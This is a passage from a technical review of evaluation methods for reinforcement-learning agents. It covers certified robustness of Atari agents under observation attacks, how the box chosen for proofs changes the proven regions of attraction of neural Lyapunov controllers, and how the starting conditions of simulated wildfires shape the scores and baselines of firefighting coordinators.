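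In RoadRunner, SA-DQN earned 44,300 when the PGD attack disturbed every frame by up to 1/255, but its greedy worst-case reward was zero. RADIAL-DQN earned about 45,000 on both measures. The zero may be too pessimistic, because loose bounds can include actions that no real disturbance would cause. The greedy measure can also be too high, because the worst action at one step does not always lead to the lowest total reward. In a small test on the first 80 frames of Freeway, it matched an exhaustive search at three disturbance sizes. At two others, it matched in 37 of 40 episodes and was too high in three.

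Oikarinen and colleagues consider their measure a better guide to robustness than the action certification rate. They point to Freeway and Pong, where SA-DQN has the higher rate but RADIAL-DQN earns the higher reward under attack. Neither case is strong evidence against the rate. In Freeway, SA-DQN was the weaker player, but the attack at 1/255 did not lower its reward, which was 30.0 with and without it. In Pong, both agents won every point at 1/255. SA-DQN collapsed only at 5/255, where it lost almost every point, and a rate measured at 1/255 does not cover disturbances that large.

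Wu and colleagues calculated true lower bounds on the reward. One of their methods builds a tree of every course the game could take under disturbances of a given size and finds the lowest reward in it. The smoothed agent cannot earn less than this, apart from a small probability of error in the smoothing. But the bound covers only one starting state and requires a game without randomness, and the search can take exponential time. Even when limited to the first 200 steps of the Atari games, it took between a few hours and five days. In Pong, it proved a reward above zero only for small disturbances.

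A faster method adds random noise to every observation and plays the game 10,000 times. It gives a lower bound on the median reward of the noisy agent under attack. For a game of H steps, noise of standard deviation σ and an attack of straight-line size ε at each step, the bound is the reward at percentile

Φ(−ε√H / σ)

of the games without an attack, before a small allowance for sampling error. If ε is a tenth of σ, this is the 13th percentile for a game of 125 steps but only about the first percentile for 500 steps. Longer games therefore get weaker guarantees even if the agent is equally robust at each step. The method also fails against an attacker who adapts to the noise as the game goes on.

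Both bounds cover the game from its start, so researchers don't have to choose which later states to test. The bounds still depend on which starting states the researchers choose. They also combine robustness with skill, since an agent that earns 100 and can lose 40 has a higher bound than one that earns 50 and can lose nothing, so papers should report the undisturbed reward next to the bound.

### More robust, or easier to verify

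The action certification rate measures what a verifier can prove with approximate bounds. A training method that uses the same kind of bounds can raise the rate by making the agent's decisions more stable or by making the network easier to analyse.

Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of SA-DQN. One used the PGD attack to search for disturbances that would change the agent's action, and training penalised those. The other based the penalty on a verifier's bounds. The rewards below are averages without an attack and under PGD at 1/255.

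| Game | Trained with PGD: reward | Under attack | Rate | Trained with bounds: reward | Under attack | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0% | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 23.7 | 0% | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,245 | 1,006 | 0% | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 34,032 | 20,402 | 0% | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

In three of the games, the attack clearly hurt the agent trained with PGD, so training with bounds made the agent more robust. In Pong, both agents won every point under attack, but one has a rate of zero and the other 100%. The rate of zero is consistent with three explanations. That agent may be robust in ways that the bounds are too loose to prove, its actions may have changed without losing a point, or a stronger attack might have beaten it.

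Oikarinen and colleagues found a similar case without robust training. An agent trained with A3C, another standard learning algorithm, won every point in Pong under attacks of 1/255 and 3/255, but its rate was zero and its greedy worst-case result was a 21–0 loss. They suggest that its network architecture and more random training made it less sensitive to small changes, neither of which necessarily helps a verifier. Li and colleagues found that CAR-DQN does not achieve a good rate when it trains with PGD instead of bounds. The same caution applies to set-based reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on whole sets of observations instead of single ones. If the verifier later uses similar sets, a higher verified share may partly reflect tighter calculations.

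SortRL is harder to compare with other agents because its proofs come from a different method. Its network is designed so that a disturbance of size ε changes each action's score by at most ε. The best action's lead over the runner-up can therefore shrink by at most 2ε, so a lead of more than 2/255 proves that no disturbance of up to 1/255 changes the decision. This check takes almost no computation. Nie and colleagues list 99.98% for SortRL and 60.2% for SA-DQN in RoadRunner, but the two agents differ in their policies, the states they visit and their verifiers.

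Papers could separate robustness from ease of verification by also reporting how many decisions an attack changes. Suppose a verifier proves 600 of agent C's 1,000 decisions robust and an attack changes 50 of the others, so the true share of robust decisions is between 60% and 95%. For agent D, the verifier proves 800 of 1,000 and the attack changes 180, so the true share is between 80% and 82%. The usual verified rate would rank D 20 points above C, although C may be more robust. The reward under attack, which these papers do report, can't replace this count, because an attack can change many of an agent's actions without lowering its reward. If the intervals overlap, the next step is to run a more precise verifier on both agents' unresolved decisions.

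## Stabilizing controllers: a comparison that reverses when the verified region grows

Many controllers bring a system to a target state and keep it there. Researchers can prove a closed-loop property for these controllers, namely that the system returns to the target from every starting state in some set. They compare controllers by the area or volume of that set. The result depends heavily on the box of states in which they looked for a proof, and enlarging the box can reverse a ranking.

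### A quantity that falls at every step

A standard test is a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The pendulum's state consists of its angle from upright and its speed of rotation, and the target is zero for both. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the controlled pendulum returns to the target. If the motor is weak, the region includes states where the pendulum leans slightly but may exclude states where it is already falling fast.

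To prove that a whole set of states belongs to the region, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy and runs down as the system approaches the target. Let x be the state, with the target at 0, and let f(x) be the state one time step later under the controller. A Lyapunov function V satisfies

V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and V(f(x)) < V(x) for every x other than 0.

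A verifier tries to prove the last condition throughout a box. Even if it succeeds, the system could leave the box before reaching the target, so the proof also needs a level set, which contains all states where V is below some limit c. If the level set lies well inside the box, a system that starts in the level set cannot leave it, because V would have to rise. V keeps falling until the system reaches the target, so the whole level set is proven to be part of the region of attraction.

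A system that moves in steps could still jump from the level set to a point outside the box where V is also low. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by choosing c below the smallest value of V at the points outside the box that the system can reach in one step. The paper also leaves a tiny area around the target out of its proofs, because V falls too little there for a solver to confirm the decrease. The proofs therefore guarantee only that the system gets close to the target.

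The classical choice is a quadratic function, V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a constant matrix. With two state variables, its level sets are ellipses. A neural network can produce level sets of other shapes, which may fit the region of attraction better.

We learn little about a controller from knowing only that it passed verification. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* that training can satisfy the conditions trivially by making V large almost everywhere, which leaves hardly any states in the level set. Papers therefore also report the size of the proven region.

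### How the box limits the size

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two state variables in which every step moves the system from x to 0.9x. The system converges to 0 from any starting point, so the region of attraction is the whole plane. The function V(x) = x₁² + x₂² falls by 19% at every step. In a box from −1 to 1, the largest level set that fits is a circle with an area of 3.14. In a box from −10 to 10, the same controller and function give an area of 314.

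The proof rule also affects the score. No step in this example leads out of the box, so the entire square (area 4) belongs to the region of attraction. Yang and colleagues use a rule that allows the region to run along the edge of the box, provided the verifier also proves that the next state stays inside. Under this rule, the score in the example rises by 27% with the same controller. The proven regions also grew when they applied the rule to pendulum and path-tracking networks trained with Wu and colleagues' code.

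For a square box from −d to d, the score is the product of two factors:

proven area = (2d)² × share of the box that the level set fills.

Wu and colleagues' pendulum results show why it helps to separate the size of the box from the fraction of it that the level set fills. Their baseline, a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), is a classical controller that multiplies the state by fixed numbers. It had a proven area of 14, while their neural method averaged 61 over ten seeds. But the LQR proof covered a box of ±5.8, and the neural proofs covered a box of ±12. The level sets filled 10.4% and 10.6% of these boxes, so almost all of the fourfold gain came from the larger box.

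Proving the condition further out is an achievement if the same verifier failed there on the baseline, but here the verifiers differed. Wu and colleagues checked LQR with another solver and treated the system as moving in continuous time rather than in discrete steps, so the smaller box may be partly due to the verification method.

### The path-tracking reversal

*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) compares five neural forms of V with a quadratic baseline, first in the training box and then in a larger one. The most successful neural form, PLNet, keeps V between 0.125 and 2 times the squared distance from the target, which prevents its level sets from becoming very long and thin.

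Ledesma Martin and Pauli used two tasks. The first was the pendulum, with a training box of ±12 for both variables. In the second, a vehicle follows a circular path with a radius of 10 metres. Its state consists of its distance from the path and its heading error, and the training box was ±3. Each form of V had its own neural controller, so the baseline is a classical function paired with a neural controller. All the controllers had the same design and started by learning to imitate LQR. The researchers ran every combination with five seeds and a limit of 15 minutes per run. If the verifier could not prove the condition in the training box, they counted the run as zero area.

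They then enlarged the box without retraining. The verifier checked one square ring after another around the training box and stopped at the first ring where it found no proof, or at a preset limit of ±30 for the pendulum and ±9 for path tracking. The table shows averages over the five seeds.

| Task | Function | Area in training box | Half-width of enlarged box | Area after enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
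| Path tracking | PLNet | 13.6 | 4.0 | 24.2 |
| Path tracking | quadratic | 12.1 | 6.4 | 55.8 |
| Pendulum | PLNet | 132.3 | 28.2 | 820.7 |
| Pendulum | quadratic | 60.5 | 27.2 | 323.8 |

On path tracking, PLNet leads by 13% in the training box, but the quadratic function's area is 2.3 times as large as PLNet's after the box is enlarged. Five seeds is a small sample, but the gap after enlargement is too wide for a single run to explain. The best PLNet run reached 35.5, and the published figures imply that the worst quadratic run reached 33.5.

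The quadratic function had the same P in every run, so the area of its largest ellipse grows with the square of the box's half-width. This makes it possible to reconstruct the individual runs from the published averages. If the box grew in steps of 1, the proofs for the quadratic function extended to ±7 in three runs, ±6 in one and ±5 in one, while PLNet's extended to ±5 in one run, ±4 in three and ±3 in one. In PLNet's smaller boxes, the quadratic function's ellipses would have an average area of 22.0, slightly less than PLNet's 24.2. PLNet therefore still fills a little more of a given box, and the reversal comes entirely from how far the proofs extended.

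Ledesma Martin and Pauli suggest that the quadratic function generalises better outside the training region. There are at least two other possible explanations:

- Loose bounds in the verifier may have stopped PLNet's expansion early, since PLNet is more complicated than a quadratic function. A search for counterexamples in the failed rings would help to settle this.
- The controllers differ as well. With the quadratic function, training adjusted only the controller, whereas with PLNet it adjusted both. The quadratic function's controller may simply work better far from the path.

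The time limit is an unlikely cause, because PLNet's path-tracking runs took 156 seconds on average, out of 900 allowed.

On the pendulum, the same reconstruction shows that four of the five runs reached the ±30 limit with both functions. The proofs extended about equally far, and PLNet ranked higher because its level sets fill more of the box. Nobody knows which function would have failed first beyond ±30, so this ranking could also change in a larger box.

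The shape of the box favours PLNet because rounder level sets fill more of it. A circle fills 79% of the square around it, while a long, slanted ellipse fills much less. In a separate test with one seed, Ledesma Martin and Pauli forced PLNet's level sets to be rounder, and its enlarged area rose from 558 to 1,511 on the pendulum and from 19.5 to 27.1 on path tracking. The path-tracking area is still less than half of the quadratic function's average. Changing the box's proportions or the unit for speed would change how much of the box each level set fills.

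The large pendulum areas also have little physical meaning. An angle of 12 radians is almost two full turns, and 30 radians is almost five. If the pendulum can rotate freely, angles one full turn apart are the same position, so the area includes the same situations several times.

Counting failed runs as zero changed a ranking among the other neural forms. ICNN-L2 failed in one of five pendulum runs. With that run included, its average area in the training box is 33.6, below the 40.1 of an ordinary network. Its four successful runs average 42.0, which would put it ahead. A developer who can retrain after a failure may care more about the average of the successful runs, as long as the paper also gives the failure rate.

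The meaning of the reversal depends on why the controllers are being compared. Enlarging the box without retraining tests how well a trained controller and its function extend beyond their training region. Someone who wants the largest provable region would instead retrain PLNet in a box of ±7, and it might then win again. Plotting the proven area against the half-width of the box would show where the ranking reverses and why, much as a curve over all radii does for image classifiers.

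### Enlarging the box during training

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, avoid a fixed box by letting it grow while the controller is learning. They train V to approximate a special function that describes the whole region of attraction:

W(x) = tanh(a ∫₀^∞ ‖φ(t, x)‖ᵖ dt).

Here φ(t, x) is the state at time t after a start at x, and a and p are positive constants. The integral adds up the system's distance from the target over time. It stays finite if the system returns quickly enough and grows without limit if the system never returns. The tanh function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, so W is below 1 inside the region of attraction and reaches 1 at its boundary. Training has two stages:

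1. Start with a small box. Train the controller and V together on a mixture of states inside the current estimate of the region and states where V is close to 1. From time to time, simulate trajectories from inside the estimate, and enlarge the box to contain every state that the successful ones pass through, plus a margin.
2. Search for states in the estimated region where V does not fall, and train on those counterexamples until the search finds no more.

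In one example, the box for the pendulum with a strong motor grew from ±1 to ±30 in angle and from ±2 to ±120 in speed. Li and colleagues report regions 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods. The table compares their averages with the best earlier method they tested on each system. The cart-pole is a pole balanced on a moving cart, and PVTOL is a simplified aircraft that takes off vertically.

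| System | State variables | Best earlier size | New size | Ratio | Strongest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 130.3 | 302.5 | 2.3 | proof |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 20.2 | 57.6 | 2.9 | proof |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 306.3 | 1,169 | 3.8 | proof |
| Path tracking, tight steering limit | 2 | 14.9 | 73.8 | 5.0 | proof |
| Path tracking, loose steering limit | 2 | 24.1 | 122.0 | 5.1 | proof |
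| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 487.5 | 2,947 | 6.0 | proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306.1 | 330 | proof |
| PVTOL | 6 | 49.9 | 19,100 | 383 | attack |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 44.5 | 6.64 million | 149,000 | attack |
| Ducted fan | 6 | – | 43,100 | – | attack |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | – | 1.17 billion | – | simulation |

On three of the two-variable systems, the gain is smaller than the stated minimum of five. The largest ratios are also partly due to the number of dimensions. In six dimensions, a region 7.3 times as wide in every direction has about 150,000 times the volume. For the cart-pole, the ratio of 330 corresponds to a region 4.3 times as wide.

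### Proofs, attacks and simulations

The 150,000-fold gain comes from comparing results that meet different standards. Yang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues formally verified their controllers for the 2D quadrotor. Li and colleagues only ran an attack on theirs, and it found no state in the region at which V fails to decrease.

They proved a weaker property for the quadrotor: if it starts in the set where V is at most 0.2, it never leaves that set. Verification took about 58 hours. The result does not prove that the quadrotor returns to the target, and in their example the reported region extends to states where V is 0.89.

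One experiment by Li and colleagues shows that simulation is a much weaker test than an attack. They trained controllers with only the first stage of their method. On both the cart-pole and the 2D quadrotor, all of these controllers passed the simulation test but failed under attack. Controllers trained with the full method passed the attack on both systems, and those from every cart-pole run were also proven stable. Passing the attack was therefore a good sign that a cart-pole controller could be verified, but one system with four variables is limited evidence about systems with six.

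For the 3D quadrotor, longer attacks often still found states where V does not fall. V is then not a valid certificate for the whole region, but the controller may still work, because the system can return to its target even if V rises along the way. More than a million simulated trajectories all returned. If their starting states were drawn independently at random from the region, the 3/n rule gives a failure rate below about three in a million at 95% confidence.

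A fair comparison would apply one standard to every method. If only proofs of return to the target count, Li and colleagues' quadrotor region doesn't count yet. If passing an attack is enough, c should also be raised for the earlier methods until an attack finds a violation, which might give them larger regions than they can prove.

Yang and colleagues found that Wu and colleagues' published proof for PVTOL was incomplete because the verification program had skipped parts of the box. After a correction, the method failed on that system. *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (Wang, Andersson and Tron, 2024) also enlarges the region during training, but its proofs cover only a neural network that approximates the system's motion, not the full model used in the simulations.

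### Time steps and fixed boxes

Li and colleagues' method treats the system as moving continuously, while all the earlier methods in their comparison treat it as moving in steps. A proof for continuous motion does not automatically cover a digital controller that updates at intervals. For example, if a controller makes x change at a rate of −50x, x shrinks to 0 in continuous time. But if the controller updates every 0.05 seconds and holds its action in between, each step changes x to x − 2.5x, or −1.5x, so x moves further from 0.

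The difference matters at the edge of the pendulum's final box. At a speed of 120 radians per second, the pendulum turns through 6 radians in 0.05 seconds, the time step that Wu and colleagues use. A digital controller with that step would act about once per turn. Li and colleagues left out two earlier continuous-time methods because the controllers of both failed to hold the system at its target, which invalidates their proofs. One was *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020), which claimed much larger regions than LQR and other classical methods. On path tracking, its controller applies no steering when the vehicle is at the target, so the vehicle would drive straight on instead of following the circle.

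The fixed boxes of the earlier methods also limited their scores. On the strong-motor pendulum and path tracking with the loose limit, Wu and colleagues' boxes have areas of 576 and 36. Li and colleagues' regions have areas of 2,947 and 122, so even a perfect function could not have matched them within those boxes. For the 2D quadrotor, the box used by Yang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues has a volume of about 2,700. Filling it completely would have improved on the best earlier result by a factor of 61, but Li and colleagues' region has about 2,400 times the volume of the box.

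Li and colleagues can fairly reply that choosing the box is part of the method. They also tested whether a growing box is enough by dropping their first stage and using only counterexample training, which failed on both the cart-pole and the quadrotor. However, this version lacked the carefully tuned controller that the earlier methods usually start from. Running those methods with their usual starting controllers in the final, larger boxes would be a better test.

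Li and colleagues' method succeeded with all five seeds on every system, according to the check listed in the table. Shi and colleagues' method succeeded in only one of five runs on the cart-pole, so the ratio of 330 compares an average with a single run.

Unlike Ledesma Martin and Pauli, Li and colleagues left failed runs out of the averages, as the small spreads show. On the weak-motor pendulum, Shi and colleagues' method averages 306 over two successful runs, and Yang and colleagues' method averages 217 over three. If failures counted as zero, Yang and colleagues' method would have the higher average, 130 to 123. Leaving out failed runs favoured the earlier methods over the new one, which had no failures.

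### A fair classical baseline

Comparing a neural controller with a classical one requires using the same equations of motion for both, but papers on the same benchmark can use different equations. On path tracking, the required turning rate depends on the vehicle's distance from the centre of the circle. Where that distance enters the formula, Ledesma Martin and Pauli's version uses the distance error, whereas the formula in Wu and colleagues' paper uses the rate at which the error changes. The difference is small in the training box but grows as the box expands.

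Both controllers also need the same limits on motor torque or steering. A stronger motor can produce any torque a weaker one can, so raising the limit can't shrink the largest achievable region. Yet in Li and colleagues' tests, Yang and colleagues' method averaged 217 with the weak motor and 71 with the strong one. The scores must therefore depend on the box, the training or the Lyapunov function as well as the torque limit.

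Researchers comparing two controllers should use the same outer box for both, or enlarge it for both by the same procedure. On path tracking, Wu and colleagues reported an average area of 9 for their best neural version and 1.8 for the best classical method, but the neural proofs covered a box of ±3 and the classical one ±0.8. In Ledesma Martin and Pauli's experiment, a quadratic function reached 12.1 in a box of ±3. This suggests that much of the fivefold gap in Wu and colleagues' results came from how the baseline was set up. It doesn't prove that the classical method would have won, because the quadratic function had a neural controller trained to suit it and the equations differ slightly.

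Finally, researchers should give a classical controller the best certificate they can find, because a small proven region may come from a poor Lyapunov function rather than a poor controller. *LyZNet* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. Its program proved within a millisecond that a pendulum with a linear controller, a common benchmark for comparing proven regions, returns to the target from every state. The pendulum's region of attraction is therefore infinite, and any finite size reported for it reflects the box or the Lyapunov function. The model has no torque limit, so the result does not carry over to pendulums with weak motors.

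Optimising P instead of fixing it in advance can improve a quadratic baseline. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) compares a neural function with both a standard and an optimised quadratic function in the same ±3 box. The neural function had the largest region of the three, which is stronger evidence for it than a comparison with the standard quadratic function alone would be.

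Yang and colleagues compared their neural controller for a 2D quadrotor with LQR under the same control limits. For LQR, they used the quadratic function that comes with its solution. They showed a larger region for the neural controller in several two-dimensional slices. This is a reasonable first comparison, but a better function for LQR might narrow the gap.

Where simulation can map the true region of attraction accurately, papers can report what share of it has been proven. Enlarging the box doesn't by itself raise this score. Liu and colleagues used the score to compare neural functions with sum-of-squares functions, which are polynomials that an optimisation program finds. Each comparison uses a single system without a separate controller, so only the proof methods differ.

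| System | Neural function | Sum-of-squares function |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator, mild nonlinearity | 94.8% | 94.1% |
| Van der Pol oscillator, strong nonlinearity | 85.2% | 70.9% |
| Two-machine power system | 82.3% | 18.5% |

The neural function's lead ranges from less than one to 64 percentage points. On the power system, the polynomial method had to approximate the equations, and raising the polynomial degree did not seem to help. On a system with ten state variables, however, Liu and colleagues proved larger regions with quadratic functions than with neural ones. They also found that an earlier neural tool did worse than a quadratic function on the Van der Pol oscillator.

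## Wildfire coordination: how an agent's score depends on where the fires start

Researchers can prove that some stabilizing controllers work from every starting state in a set. For more complicated tasks, they often have no such proof and instead simulate the agent from a sample of starting conditions. Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026) did this in *Brittle by Design?* for an agent that directs firefighting aircraft. Their simulations prove nothing about fires they did not simulate. However, the researchers varied where the fires start and tested two simple baselines on the same fires, so their results show how much the choice of starting points can change a score.

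### The task, the score and the baselines

The German Aerospace Center developed the simulator, which divides a 10 by 10 km area into cells with different fuels. Five seaplanes and five smaller electric aircraft fight each fire. Every ten minutes the agent, called the coordinator, gives each aircraft one of 17 tactics, which specify what to protect, how to follow the fire and how to drop the load. An episode ends when the fire is contained, when it leaves the area or after 24 hours.

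The score for one fire is

1 − (burnt area + cost + emissions + casualties)/4 − E.

Each of the four kinds of damage is a fraction of the most that could occur in the area, and E is 1 if the fire leaves the area and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging over many fires gives

mean score = share of fires that stay in the area − mean damage.

Çetinkaya and colleagues used two main scenarios. Palisades is based on the January 2025 fire in coastal California, and Pyrenees is a hypothetical fire near a small mountain town. They trained one coordinator on each scenario and a third on both, using 150,000 simulated fires for each coordinator.

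They then tested every policy on the same 1,000 fires per scenario, with the same weather, so no policy could get an easier set of starts. Some agents can get easier starts when researchers test game-playing agents around the states each agent visits.

The first baseline, random tactics, gives each aircraft a new random tactic every ten minutes. The second is a fixed heuristic in which the electric aircraft protect water sources and the seaplanes protect urban areas.

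### One ignition point or four square kilometres

In the main experiments, each fire starts at a random point in a 4-square-kilometre region. The team also trained a Pyrenees coordinator on fires that all started at the centre of this region, without changing anything else. This single-point coordinator averaged 0.927 on fires that started at the centre and −0.069 when the starting points varied. The table shows how all the policies did with varied starting points.

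| Policy | Mean score | Lead over random tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on varied fires in both scenarios | 0.018 | 0.140 |
| Trained on varied Pyrenees fires | 0.017 | 0.139 |
| Trained on one Pyrenees ignition point | −0.069 | 0.053 |
| Heuristic | −0.088 | 0.034 |
| Trained on varied Palisades fires | −0.113 | 0.009 |
| Random tactics | −0.122 | – |

The scores of 0.927 and 0.017 come from different fires, so the gap between them isn't evidence that training on one point works far better. When both coordinators are tested on the same varied fires, the one trained on a single point scores 0.086 less than the one trained on varied Pyrenees fires. That difference is about 62% of the latter's lead over random tactics.

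The single-point coordinator's score falls by 0.996 between the two tests, but this overstates the harm from narrow training, because the varied fires are probably harder as well as unfamiliar. Çetinkaya and colleagues write that the two coordinators with varied training in the Pyrenees also "perform well" on the fixed fire, although they never trained on it. Yet the one that trained only in the Pyrenees keeps just 15.5% of the varied fires inside the area, so the fixed fire at the centre is probably much easier to contain than most fires in the region.

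Part of the harm may arise because the coordinator's inputs include the coordinates of the ignition point. If these coordinates never change during training, the network cannot learn how to respond to different values.

The specialised coordinator still beats both baselines on varied fires, so some of what it learned is useful elsewhere, but its lead over the heuristic is only 0.019. Çetinkaya and colleagues report this lead as statistically significant, although the margins of error they give for other pairs of policies in the Pyrenees range from 0.013 to 0.023.

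Those margins account for the choice of fires but not the training seed, since the study reports one training run per coordinator. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) trains each method with eight seeds and tests all of them on the same thirty fires, so its margins account only for differences between seeds.

### How hard is the fixed fire?

How far the 0.927 exceeds the baselines depends on their scores on the same fire. *Brittle by Design?* plots those scores in a chart but doesn't give the numbers. Training would have added about 0.03 if random tactics averaged 0.90 on that fire, but more than 1 if they averaged −0.122, as they did on the varied fires.

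The training curve suggests a substantial gain, since the single-point coordinator's score rose steeply over roughly the first 25,000 fires and an untrained coordinator acts much like random tactics. But the curve can't replace the baseline's score.

The same team's earlier study, *Leveraging High-Fidelity Digital Models and Reinforcement Learning for Mission Engineering* (2025), gives a baseline score for a fixed fire. In a Palisades scenario with two large tanker aircraft, the trained coordinator averaged 0.911 over its last 1,000 simulations, and random tactics averaged 0.755. In half of the simulations, random tactics scored at least 0.888. The coordinator therefore scored high mostly because the task was easy, which the team attributes to the tankers' large capacity. The Pyrenees scenario and fleet are different, so these figures do not show how hard that fire is.

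The Palisades coordinator scores 0.972 in its own scenario, while the Pyrenees coordinator scores 0.017 in its own. Compared with a baseline of random tactics, however, the Pyrenees coordinator gained slightly more from training, with a lead of 0.139 versus 0.112 for the Palisades coordinator.

The fleet may be too small to contain the fire whatever it does, so a low baseline score does not necessarily mean that better tactics would help. Çetinkaya and colleagues tested the coordinators at two extremes, adverse and mild weather, without retraining them. The adverse weather is 5 °C hotter than normal, with humidity 10 percentage points lower and 20% more wind. The mild weather is cooler, damper and less windy than normal. The table compares the coordinator trained on both scenarios with the better of the two baselines.

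| Scenario and weather | Coordinator | Better baseline | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, mild | about 0.996 | about 0.996 | about 0 |
| Palisades, normal | 0.973 | 0.860 | 0.113 |
| Pyrenees, mild | 0.365 | 0.265 | 0.100 |
| Palisades, adverse | 0.380 | 0.148 | 0.232 |
| Pyrenees, normal | 0.018 | −0.088 | 0.106 |
| Pyrenees, adverse | −0.144 | −0.183 | 0.039 |

The lead disappears when almost any tactics work and shrinks when almost none do, much as differences between image classifiers disappear at very small and very large radii. In Palisades, training shows no benefit in mild weather and the largest benefit in the table in adverse weather, so the conclusion about training depends on which weather is tested.

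Random behaviour is also only a rough guide to how hard a task is to learn. In *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026) ran 10,000 untrained networks on tasks in which a robot arm reaches for a target. The spread of scores correctly suggested that an arm with two joints is harder to control than an arm with one. But when the reward depended on the distance to the target, a published measure that condenses such scores into one number ranked the two-joint arm as the easiest, although agents took longest to learn to control it.

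### Stronger simple baselines

The heuristic is a weak test of whether a coordinator needs training. In Palisades it scores 0.853, slightly below random tactics. Çetinkaya and colleagues acknowledge that it is a single static rule and that other heuristics may perform better.

Searching for the best static rule would strengthen the comparison. With 17 tactics for each of the two types of aircraft, there are 289 rules that give every aircraft of a type the same tactic throughout. Trying each on 100 training fires would take 28,900 simulations, less than a fifth of one coordinator's training budget. The best rule could then be compared with the coordinators on the test fires. If the coordinators still did better, that would be stronger evidence that changing tactics as the fire develops helps.

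*Predictive and Prescriptive AI toward Optimizing Wildfire Suppression* (2026) compares its method for assigning crews to fires with a wider range of baselines. One assigns crews at random, and the others give priority to the closest fires, the largest fires, or the fires where the next crew should save the most land. If an optimised plan beats the first three baselines but not the last, predicting one step ahead may be enough.

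Whether a trained policy beats a heuristic can also depend on the scenario. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit*, one training method scored best among the trained policies in all five scenarios. It beat a scripted heuristic in three of them, including one with a wider ignition area, and lost to it in the other two. The heuristic is a demanding baseline because it sees the true fire and every agent's position.

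### When one starting point is enough

Testing from one starting point is legitimate when the system always starts there, as with a machine that returns to the same position before each job. It can also suit a planner worried about one hazard, or a developer checking that a training method can learn anything. The claim then has to be limited to that starting point, and the baselines have to be tested from it too.

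Even then, the agent can also train from other starting points. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) trains the agent from a broader set of starting states but still measures its performance from the usual ones. It evaluates robustness on a separate set, because an agent that does well from one set of starts may not do well from another.

Using the same starting conditions for training and testing becomes a problem when researchers present the score as a measure of general ability. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines LIBERO, a widely used test for models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for tiny shifts in where the objects start. Leading models succeed more than 90% of the time.

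When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects further, success fell to zero for two of the three models they tested. The third still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks, a difference that had not appeared in the standard test. The models often reached for an object's usual position even after the team had removed the object.

A policy that chooses its actions without observing how events develop is a useful baseline for detecting this problem. *SMACv2* (2022) tested such policies on a widely used benchmark of StarCraft battles, and they still won often in several scenarios. Those scenarios had so little randomness that an agent only had to learn good actions for one course of events. The same check would work for the fixed fire, where a coordinator that sees only the clock could learn a schedule of tactics. If it scored close to 0.927, the test would not show that the original coordinator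 responds to the fire.

The starting point can also determine how much of the task is left. *Where It Breaks* (2026) trained a Pac-Man agent partly from mid-game positions and found that it could succeed often from these restarts but less often from the normal start. Similarly, a shorter delay before the firefighting aircraft take off would usually leave them a smaller fire to fight. The delay is 30 minutes in Pyrenees and an hour in Palisades.

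### Moving to another place

The varied test is also limited, because its ignition points come from the same 4 square kilometres as the training points. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that when an agent trains on the full range of conditions, testing it on new draws from that range can detect memorising but reveals little else about generalisation. Çetinkaya and colleagues therefore also tested each coordinator in scenarios it had not trained on, including Salamis, a Greek island that was new to all the coordinators. Ignition points varied in every scenario.

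| Policy | Palisades | Salamis | Pyrenees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both scenarios | 0.973 | 0.824 | 0.018 |
| Trained on Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.785 | 0.017 |
| Trained on Palisades | 0.972 | 0.381 | −0.113 |
| Heuristic | 0.853 | 0.588 | −0.088 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | 0.420 | −0.122 |

In Palisades, the Palisades coordinator is nearly tied for first and beats the Pyrenees coordinator by 0.029. This difference is called insignificant at one point in the paper, but it is significant under the paper's own statistical test. In Salamis, the Palisades coordinator comes last, 0.404 behind the Pyrenees coordinator and below random tactics. Without the baselines, its score of 0.381 in Salamis might look like partial success, because it is far above any policy's score in Pyrenees.

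Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that skills transfer from hard scenarios to easier ones but not the reverse. In Palisades, random tactics keep 87.9% of fires inside the area, so a coordinator trained there sees few fires where better tactics would change the outcome. This is plausible, but the evidence is one training run in each of two places. The places also differ in terrain, fuel and wind direction, any of which could explain why one coordinator transfers better.

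Training a coordinator in Palisades under adverse weather would help separate these explanations. The place would be the same, but far more fires would escape under random tactics. If difficulty is what matters, this coordinator should do better in Salamis and Pyrenees than the one trained in Palisades under normal weather.
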